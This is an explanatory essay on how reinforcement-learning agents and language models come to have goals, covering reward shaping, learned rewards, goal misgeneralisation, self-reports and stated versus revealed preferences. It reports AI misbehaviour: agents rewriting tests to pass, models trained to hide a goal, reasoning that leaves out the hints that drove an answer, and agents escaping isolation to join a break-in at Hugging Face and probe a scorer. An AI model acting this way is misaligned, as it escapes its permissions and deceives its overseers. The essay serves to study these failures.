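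The first probe was modestly accurate. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model went on to solve than to one it failed, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for one small model it was a better predictor than the probe on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly measuring how hard a question looks, rather than forecasting success from the model's own abilities. Accuracy at the end of the answer was mostly above 0.8, but by then the probe can also use the finished reasoning.

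A probe can show that information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it, because the probe learned to extract the information and the model may never do so. Xu and colleagues also trained and tested the second probe only on paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3, so its results give little evidence about ordinary steps.

To test whether the model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy only to 74.6%. When they zeroed the value neurons in one layer and tested other tasks, the model reasoned much worse but recalled facts about as well as before.

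There is a simpler explanation for this apparently strong evidence. Some positions in a model's internal state carry unusually large numbers, and removing them can disrupt everything that follows. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons may overlap with such positions, and they call the results preliminary. The intact factual recall is evidence against general damage, but it is not decisive. If the damage caused an error in one step out of 200, a one-step answer would still be right 99.5% of the time, but a 200-step solution would be right only about 37% of the time.

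Changing the estimate would be a sharper test than deleting it. If the model uses these neurons to track how well it is doing, then lowering their signal halfway through a sound solution should make the model abandon it and try something else. Raising the signal after an error should make the model carry on. General damage would make the model worse in both cases but wouldn't produce these opposite changes.

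## What happens when the estimate and the reward come apart?

Experience often corrects a wrong estimate of reward. A rat that works for a light gradually stops once the light no longer comes with food. Other mismatches last longer, because the reward itself is wrong or because the agent never meets a situation that would expose its mistake.

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot and rewards it for the dust it collects. The robot may knock over a vase to reach a dusty corner, because the reward leaves out something the company wanted. If the company also rewards each trip to the dustbin, which is only a means to a clean room, the robot may go back and forth to the bin without cleaning anything. And if all the dust in the training rooms lay on rugs, the robot may learn to aim for vacuuming rugs, which fits the reward in training but leads it to ignore a dusty wooden floor in a customer's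 home.

A perfect critic would prevent the mistake with the rugs. It wouldn't prevent breaking the vase or making trips to the bin, because those behaviours actually earn the most reward.

### When the reward leaves something out

The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrate an incomplete reward with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. The notes also quote Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people who can't easily interfere with a machine had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

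In chess, a programmer can simply reward winning, but most tasks have no rule that defines success so clearly. Someone who wants useful software might reward an agent when its code passes a set of automatic tests. The agent can then earn full marks by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

Better learning doesn't help when the reward function itself has errors. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues that training tends to fit an agent's motives to the reward function too closely, so that the agent exploits those errors. One could stop updating the motives before the fit gets that close. Byrnes thinks the simplest version of this is too crude, and that any version creates new problems because the agent's aims would depend on what it happened to learn before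 the updates stopped.

### Paying for the halfway point

Engineers often reward progress to speed up learning, but this can go wrong. For example, an agent stands at the start of a path, and one step takes it to a halfway point. From there it can step back to the start or step forward to the finish, where it earns 1 and the task ends. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ from the start, and walking back and forth is worth nothing.

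Now the engineer adds a reward of 0.5 for each visit to the halfway point. Finishing is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$. But an agent that always turns back at the halfway point earns 0.5 on its first step and again on every second step after that:

$$0.5 + 0.9^2 \times 0.5 + 0.9^4 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.63$$

The best plan is now to keep circling and never finish. In this example, a smaller bonus would fix the problem only if it were below about 0.21. If $\gamma$ were raised to 0.99, giving future rewards more weight, the bonus would have to be below about 0.02.

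Some agents have learned to collect reward without doing what their designers wanted. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the program rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In a boat-racing game, the designers wanted an agent to finish laps quickly but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

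A critic also gives the halfway point a high value, but this doesn't make the agent circle. Without the bonus, the start has a value of 0.9 and the halfway point a value of 1. The step forward produces a TD error of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$, and the step back produces one of $0.9 \times 0.9 - 1 = -0.19$. The critic penalizes turning back because it reinforces only improvements in its forecast.

### A bonus that an agent can't collect twice

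A bonus for progress can work in the same way, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The engineer first gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the halfway point has a potential of 0.5, and the start and the finish have a potential of 0. The step to the halfway point earns a bonus of $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, and the step back earns $0.9 \times 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. The step back comes one step later, so the loop is worth $0.45 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = 0$. The step from the halfway point to the finish earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so finishing is worth $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, the same as without the bonuses.

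| Plan | No bonus | 0.5 for each visit | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Circle for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

This works for any path. The agent gains a situation's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, and after discounting the two amounts cancel. Only the potential of the starting point remains, which is the same for every plan. Klassen sets out the general proof that the bonus lowers the value of every action in a situation $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

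In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of bonus is always safe. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse plan look best unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

If the engineer could set each potential to the true value, the reward plus the bonus would be $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the TD error. In the example, both steps towards the finish would earn 0, and turning back would immediately earn −0.19. The agent could then learn the task by looking only one step ahead. An engineer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough guess based on the distance to the goal can still speed up learning. A bad guess may slow learning, but it doesn't change which plan is best.

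Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives this kind of bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but instead starts with the potentials as its estimates. An engineer who believes the halfway point is useful can therefore put that belief into the agent's initial estimates, where experience can correct it.

### When people's choices mix means and ends

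An engineer who writes a bonus by hand can check its form, but the same mistake is harder to notice when a program learns the reward from people's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy, in which case she would prefer the assistant to find a healthier ice cream.

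They then ask how much damage it does if a learned reward mixes up the two. The agent would still be seeking things that people value, so the damage could be small. They test this in a model with three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches an instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. It can stay there for any number of steps or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state.

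For example, let $M$ be 100 and the average wait 98 steps. A full round takes 100 steps and earns $100 - 1 = 99$, or 0.99 per step. This is the best the agent can do. The worst is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which earns −1 per step.

The instrumental state has a high value because an agent already there has skipped the wait. At 0.99 per step, skipping 98 steps adds about 97 to its value. If the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, with the value of the common state set to 0, the instrumental state gets $0.97 \times (-1) + 0.03 \times 97 \approx 1.94$ per step. A full round gets about 1.02 per step, since the agent still spends most of its time waiting. The agent therefore stays in the instrumental state, and the people it works for get the worst possible result. With these numbers, a share of value slightly above 2% is enough for this to happen.

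Marklund and colleagues prove the general version. They call the share of value $\beta$, the degree of conflation, and define it by

$$c\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward, $r$ the true one and $V_*$ the value under the best policy. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale the learned reward, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. However small $\beta$ is, as long as it stays above some fixed level, the agent will stay in the instrumental state if $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough.

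They also show how value could get into a learned reward. In the usual method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and a program finds rewards that explain their choices. The method assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. But someone watching a robot search for treasure will probably prefer the clip in which it gets closer, even if it doesn't reach the treasure in either. The program can explain that choice only by giving a reward for being close. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same situation, and the comparisons connect all the situations, with enough data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

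The best real example comes from an earlier study of agents that played Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the experiment shows that the learned reward rose as the agent climbed, as one would expect if the program had treated progress as a reward. This makes it less likely that the agent stopped only because it hadn't learned the next move.

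Marklund and colleagues say their theorem covers only the three-state model. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can often visit states with high value and low reward. They also think real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorem therefore shows that a small error can be disastrous, but not how often it will be.

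They illustrate these conditions with a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the reward model learned from transcripts that resisting for a minute is good, the AI could keep asking for one minute and never move on. A cured patient would leave, and the AI would get no more reward from them. A company would probably notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the AI might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own fix.

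People giving feedback may instead be judging an action's advantage, which is how good the action is compared with the best one available. In theory, reading their feedback this way avoids the problem, because a reward equal to the true advantage leaves the best policy unchanged. Such a reward works like a potential-based bonus with the true values as potentials. However, Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents trained on an approximate advantage did badly.

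Evolution may similarly have favored desires for things that are means to reproduction. Food and play help an animal survive and reproduce, but the animal enjoys them right away, before they can affect how many descendants it has. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists use this to explain why such desires seem innate even though their link to reproduction is indirect. On this view, an animal wants a primary reinforcer for its own sake, although the desire evolved because it helped animals reproduce. Direct rewards let the animal learn within its lifetime.

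### An aim that fits only the training levels

An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

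Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so the reward alone could not have determined which aim the agent learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated what else might determine this. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained with another object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts for each pair.

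The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between such objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape. The agents also kept aims from the first stage after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the new feature of the second object much less than they otherwise would have.

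This resembles blocking, in which an animal learns little about a light because a tone already predicts the puff of air. Brown and Young say that models of animal learning partly inspired their method, which predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The older Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the right pattern in a rough calculation. Suppose an agent first learns to reach a red diamond, and red and diamond each gain a strength of 0.5, for a total of 1. It then learns to reach a red cross. Red already provides 0.5, so red and cross share only the remaining 0.5. The table compares this with training in the opposite order.

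| Feature | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cross | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agents prefer different shapes when they get the same training in a different order. Brown and Young also found strong order effects when the objects shared a feature. An agent's aims therefore depend on its whole training history, so knowing only the final reward function isn't enough to work them out.

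These agents were small networks that learned from pictures of mazes, so we can learn little about language models from their particular preferences. The effect of earlier training is more likely to carry over, since developers also train language models in several stages. Brown and Young cite several studies in which models behaved in unexpected and sometimes worrying ways after further training on a new objective. But a language model starts with a vast amount of knowledge from text, which might matter more than the order of a few tasks.

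Developers can reduce the problem by changing which situations an agent trains on. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end in only one of every 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs right still collects 99.9% of the coins, so a method that maximises average reward can gain little by changing it. Another method uses regret, the difference between the reward the agent received in a level and the most it could have received. The agent's regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in the unusual ones, so a program designed to reduce the largest regret will concentrate on the unusual levels.

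*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can still learn the wrong aim when it comes close to the highest average reward, but not when it truly minimises its largest regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were also more robust than sampling levels at random, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. The approach requires a training program that can produce levels where the intended aim and the wrong one differ. The designers of CoinRun could do this by moving a coin, but it is much harder to create a convincing situation in which a language model could, say, take over the computers that train it.

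### Plans judged by the critic

Byrnes describes how goal misgeneralisation could arise in an agent that plans ahead. Such an agent imagines several plans and uses its critic to estimate how good each one is. The reward function plays no part in this comparison, because it rewards only what actually happens. Training brings the critic's estimates close to the true rewards in familiar situations, but an inventive agent will think of plans unlike anything it has tried. If the critic overrates one of these, the agent carries it out, and the reward corrects the estimate only afterwards. This correction comes soon enough for most mistakes, but too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function.

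Byrnes's example from human life is an addictive drug. Many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would feel good. In Byrnes's terms, the reward function would give the drug a positive value, but the critic gives it a negative one, and the critic's value determines what the person does. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids, which changes their own reward function to match their critic. We approve of this because we are on the person's side, but a programmer would have reason to worry if an agent changed its own reward function in the same way.

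One reply is that a value function should differ from the reward function, so a disagreement between the two isn't a fault in itself. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 5 today and −1 on every later day, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The discounted later rewards add up to $-9$, so a critic that gives taking the drug a value of $-4$ is predicting reward correctly, even though the immediate reward is 5.

On this view, a critic should be judged by whether its estimates match the rewards that would actually follow, which is the same condition that TD learning is designed to meet. Whether the critic in Byrnes's example passes this test depends on the numbers. If the drug reduced reward by only 0.3 on each later day, its value would be $5 - 2.7 = +2.3$, and a critic that rated it at −4 would be wrong about the reward, even if the person were glad to have avoided the drug.

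The reply improves the definition but doesn't resolve Byrnes's main worry. A critic can be accurate on average and still be dangerous, because when an agent always picks the highest-rated plan, the size of the critic's worst errors matters more than the average. Suppose the critic is exactly right about 999 plans with values between 0 and 5, but rates one disastrous plan at 6 when its true value is −100. Its average error is only about 0.1, yet the agent will pick the disaster. The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that the critic badly overrates.

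### Does an agent come to want its reward?

Some alignment researchers dispute the common assumption that an agent trained on reward will end up pursuing reward. They argue that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and that those thoughts are usually about something other than reward. If a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts a bottle in the recycling bin, the robot is probably attending to bottles and bins when the reward comes. Training therefore makes it better at finding bottles and more inclined to pick them up, but doesn't automatically make it care about the button.

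The robot might later learn that it can get a reward by pressing the button itself. But if it already cares about recycling, it has a reason not to press it, because a robot that learned to press buttons would recycle fewer bottles. People reason in a similar way when they refuse an addictive drug.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but the researchers argue that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably comes with reward. If every reward follows a bottle in the bin, agents that seek reward and agents that seek full bins do equally well. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. The theorems that guarantee a learner will eventually find the policy with the most reward typically assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation, which no agent in the real world can do.

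This argument is convincing when applied to a robot that starts with no information about rewards. It is weaker for a language model, which is trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. Such a model can try to predict what the grader will accept, and if this helps it score well, training makes it do so more often. One proponent of the argument has conceded that it left out this effect of pretraining and that only evidence can settle the question.

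Training on varied tasks also favours a model that cares about its score, because wanting to pass the test helps with every task that has one, whereas an interest in geometry helps only with geometry problems. Wanting to do what the user asked is just as general, so the outcome depends on how training treats the cases where the two motives lead to different behaviour. Suppose 5 tasks in every 100 have faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. A model that cares about the user and a model that cares about the score do equally well on the other 95, but the second can earn up to 5 points more by cheating on the faulty ones. It loses this advantage if the graders reliably catch and punish cheating. However, Byrnes points out that a penalty for cheating is in practice a penalty for getting caught, so a model could learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that graders detect.

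Some evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

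METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. They classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and as finding solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30%. These figures are rough because METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The sample also excluded agents that didn't join the attack, and an agent's written reasoning may not show what drives it.

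Even so, the finding counts against the idea that trained agents will rarely pursue a score for its own sake. After deciding that the exercise was impossible, many of these agents studied the scorer for ways to make a failure count as a success. An agent that cared only about solving the exercise would have had little reason to do that.

However, the agents weren't simply maximising their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. Several of these agents thought they had already lost their own chance of passing, so they were giving up little, but METR also found agents that shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. Training may have rewarded cooperation, or the models may have picked it up from human writing. METR can't say, because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

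The incident also fits part of the argument that reward isn't what agents learn to pursue. This was an evaluation, so passing would presumably not have reinforced the agents' behavior. If they had learned to seek passes because passes came with reward in training, a pass was a secondary reinforcer, much as a poker chip was for Wolfe's chimpanzees. The agents also misjudged what they needed to do to pass. They had found a way to produce answers without solving the exercises, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they spent much of their effort trying to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't included such a check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

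## Do an agent's stated goals show what it pursues?

METR inferred the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly from what those agents had written. People do much the same when they ask a friend why she took a job. This method works only if the stated reasons are connected in some way to what produces the behaviour. It also doesn't settle which of at least five candidates counts as the agent's real goal.

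### Five answers for one person

Suppose Anna, a 63-year-old accountant, says she works for her family's sake. She took the job when her children were small and money was short. The children now earn more than she does and have told her to stop worrying about them, yet she spends most Saturdays at the office and misses family lunches.

| Candidate | Anna's goal on this reading | How to find out |
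|---|---|---|
| What evolution or a designer selected for | Descendants who survive | Study how people evolved |
| Reward function | Food, comfort, company, perhaps learning | See what people like without training |
| Learned values | Finished accounts, a full diary, her salary | See what attracts her before she thinks about where it leads |
| Pattern in her choices | Being at the office | See what she gives up to be there |
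| What she says | Her family's welfare | Ask her |

Evolution may explain why Anna cares about children at all, but she stopped at two and has never regretted it. A machine may also pursue something other than what its designers wanted, as the agents that ran past the coin did.

Her reward function doesn't explain much either. Solving a tax problem may satisfy her curiosity, and her colleagues are good company, but she could find interesting problems and good company elsewhere. Her learned values explain more, because for twenty years her work paid for rent, shoes and school trips. The office may have kept the value it gained then, much as a light still attracted rats after their food had gone bad.

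Inferring her goal from her choices also requires knowing what she believes. Suppose she picks the office over lunch on 8 Saturdays out of 10 when the firm pays overtime, and on 7 out of 10 when it doesn't. Pay apparently makes little difference. She may love accounting, or she may want to avoid a son-in-law she can't stand. She may also really be working for her family, because she thinks her children need money but are too proud to admit it.

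Anna's explanation could be why she started but no longer why she continues. One could test this by proving to her that the family is secure. If she then cuts her hours, she was probably working for their benefit. If she carries on and gives the same reason, either it no longer explains why she works or she has come to value providing for them whether or not they benefit.

### People sometimes give reasons that can't be right

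In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their behaviour, and instead guess from general ideas about what usually causes behaviour of that kind. In one of their experiments, passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the one they thought best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

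Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that such experiments ask people for something they can't know, because the effect of position shows up only when many people's choices are compared, and each person made just one. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that people probably looked at the stockings from left to right and, finding no difference, settled on the last pair. If so, position determined which pair came last but wasn't anyone's reason for choosing it.

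Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2005 by changing the outcome of individual choices. They showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. On three of the fifteen pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the volunteer had rejected. Volunteers detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

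This result, known as choice blindness, shows that people will sincerely defend a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show that they had no access to their reasons when they chose, since they explained themselves only after the swap, with the wrong photograph in front of them. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer helped the volunteers describe carefully how they had chosen. With this help, volunteers detected 80% of the swaps. So people can sometimes report more about a choice than they do when someone simply asks them why.

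It is hard to say how much of this applies to Anna. The volunteers looked at each pair of faces for a few seconds, whereas she has thought about her job for decades, though she has also had that long to rehearse the same explanation.

People may also learn things in ways that their stated beliefs only partly reflect. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Olsson and Phelps on three ways of learning to fear a face. Some people received shocks after seeing the face, some watched another person receive them, and some were only told that the face meant a shock. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. People in all three groups could have said "that face means a shock",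 so that statement would have been little help in predicting who would still react.

### How a stated goal can change behaviour

A stated goal can start to influence behaviour even if it began as a poor explanation of it, because stating the goal can change what a person's choices lead to. Suppose Anna finds a Saturday at the office worth 8 and a family lunch worth 7. If she promises her daughter that she will come to lunch, she will lose some of her daughter's approval if she goes to the office instead. If that loss lowers the value of the office by 2, to 6, she goes to lunch.

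Goals put into words also help people plan for situations they have never experienced. Someone who has never been rewarded for retiring can still decide to retire at sixty-five, and can save money, train a successor and arrange a place to live with that date in mind.

Experiments suggest that changing people's intentions has a moderate effect on their behaviour. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured what they did. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. Stating an intention more specifically seems to help. In the same year, Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of plans that name a situation and a response, such as "if it is noon, I will leave the office". Making such plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations.

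A commitment can be stronger if people lose something by breaking it. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About one in nine accepted, but smokers who were offered the account, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference remained after a year. The money at stake may have had more effect than the stated goal, but the smokers who opened an account had acted on that goal by changing their own future rewards.

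A language model that writes out its reasoning can influence itself in a similar way. Each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a plan at the start of an answer can affect everything that follows.

### Do language models have goals at all?

Sutton thinks a language model has no goal, so its statements about its goals can't describe one. In his interview with Patel, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence". He holds that an agent with a goal can tell better actions from worse ones because some bring more reward. A model in pretraining only learns what a person wrote next. Pretraining doesn't define a right thing to say, so the model can't find out whether it said it.

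Patel answered that the model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because a prediction doesn't change which token comes next. Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seem to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof", but he thought mathematics was a special case, because a mathematician can calculate the consequences of a step, while the consequences of an act in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

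Patel continued the argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he described imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes. In each episode, the model predicts one token and earns more reward the better it predicted the real one. He also noted that today's models go through a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as writing software that works.

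The comparison with one-token episodes doesn't refute Sutton, because a learner whose episodes last one token never has to accept a loss now for a gain later, as a chess player does in a sacrifice. Sutton is right that pretraining doesn't reward the model for bringing anything about. But the later training does, and not only in mathematics. A coding agent that runs a program and sees it crash is learning from the consequences of its own actions.

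Even without reinforcement learning, a model's choices may form a goal-like pattern. A model that imitates a strong chess player will defend its king, and its opponent will have to treat it as trying to win. Sutton would say that the goal belongs to the player it imitates, but where the pattern comes from matters less to the opponent than how the model plays.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out a way to test for such patterns directly, using grid worlds. Researchers first check the agent's basic skills, because an agent that keeps failing may lack ability rather than a goal. They then alter the grid without making the task harder or easier and see whether the agent behaves as before. Finally, they use probes to look for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. As with the "value neurons" described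 earlier, finding such information doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### Asking a model about itself

Models can sometimes describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money in which the trained answer was always the riskier one. The examples never named this tendency, but the model later described itself with words like "bold" and rated its appetite for risk higher than a model trained on cautious answers did. A model they trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. Some models could also report that they had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, but they couldn't normally name the trigger.

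These models didn't learn about themselves from a description, so the results are good evidence that training can affect self-reports and behaviour together. The results don't show that the model observes its own motives. Schulz and Scheuber suggest a control for cases like this, the "told copy", in which an untrained copy of the model reads the training examples, or a description of them, and then answers the same questions. If the copy gives the same answers, reading the examples had the same effect as training on them. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced similar states in them, and found none that had run this control.

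Schulz and Scheuber also tested whether other models could predict what a model says after reading a text. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading accounts of traumatic events, and its score fell again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers how a person who read those texts would score. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes, although they said they didn't know the study. The scores therefore can't distinguish a model in an anxious state from one that is continuing a familiar kind of story. Likewise, an assistant's statement that it wants to help people is weak evidence of what that assistant pursues if other models could have predicted it.

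A developer can also train a model to hide its aim, as Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit all but five of them. The model exploited those five as well, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of tricks. They then trained it not to admit this aim.

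Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing about the hidden aim. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The model concealed the aim when it wrote as the assistant, but often revealed it when the researchers had it write the user's part of the conversation. These results show that a model's denial can be useless as evidence of what it pursues. They don't show how often ordinary training produces hidden aims, because the researchers deliberately gave the model this one.

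Models may also fail to mention what influenced their answers, even when they haven't been trained to hide it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

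They also trained a model in six settings where following a hint earned a reward even though the answer was wrong. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Smith and Miller's objection to the stocking experiment is weaker here, because the same model can answer the same question twice and the hint is in the text it reads. However, a multiple-choice question needs little reasoning. If a task is so hard that the model must write out the steps to do it, the text is more likely to show what the model is doing.

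An agent may also state a mixture of goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents managed simulated investments, and some switched between goals such as raising profits and cutting emissions. At the end of the run, the agents stated their goal, and another model classified the statements. In the simplest version of the switch, agents whose stated goal had drifted nearly always gave a blend of the two goals. Only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal alone.

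### Comparing what models say with what they choose

Economists call the preferences that people report stated preferences, and those they infer from choices revealed preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the two in simulated medical decisions. They used four models and four conditions, including heart disease and diabetes. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of illness, $p$. In a separate conversation it called the patient ill, called the patient well, or deferred the decision. The expected costs of these options are

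$$\text{ill: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{well: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of being ill, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and deferring does 0.6. Calling the patient ill has an expected harm of 0.9. If a missed illness does 4 units of harm, calling the patient well has an expected harm of only 0.4 and is the best choice. If a missed illness does 10 units, calling the patient well has an expected harm of 1, and deferring is better. So if a model's stated goals treat a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm, but the model calls this patient well, it is acting as if a missed illness were less than six times as bad.

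Yamin and colleagues asked each model for its costs and also inferred them from its decisions. The costs a model stated for the task in general predicted between 24% and 58% of its decisions, depending on the model, while the inferred costs predicted between 61% and 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. But picking at random among the three options would match a third of the decisions on average, so the lowest-scoring model's stated costs predicted its decisions worse than chance.

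The choices didn't reveal a fixed set of priorities either. In some conditions the models deferred almost every decision, which makes their decisions easy to predict. When the prompt included a probability of illness, the inferred costs predicted 85% to 100% of the decisions, but the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The stated probability should have changed only the models' beliefs, but it also seemed to change their priorities.

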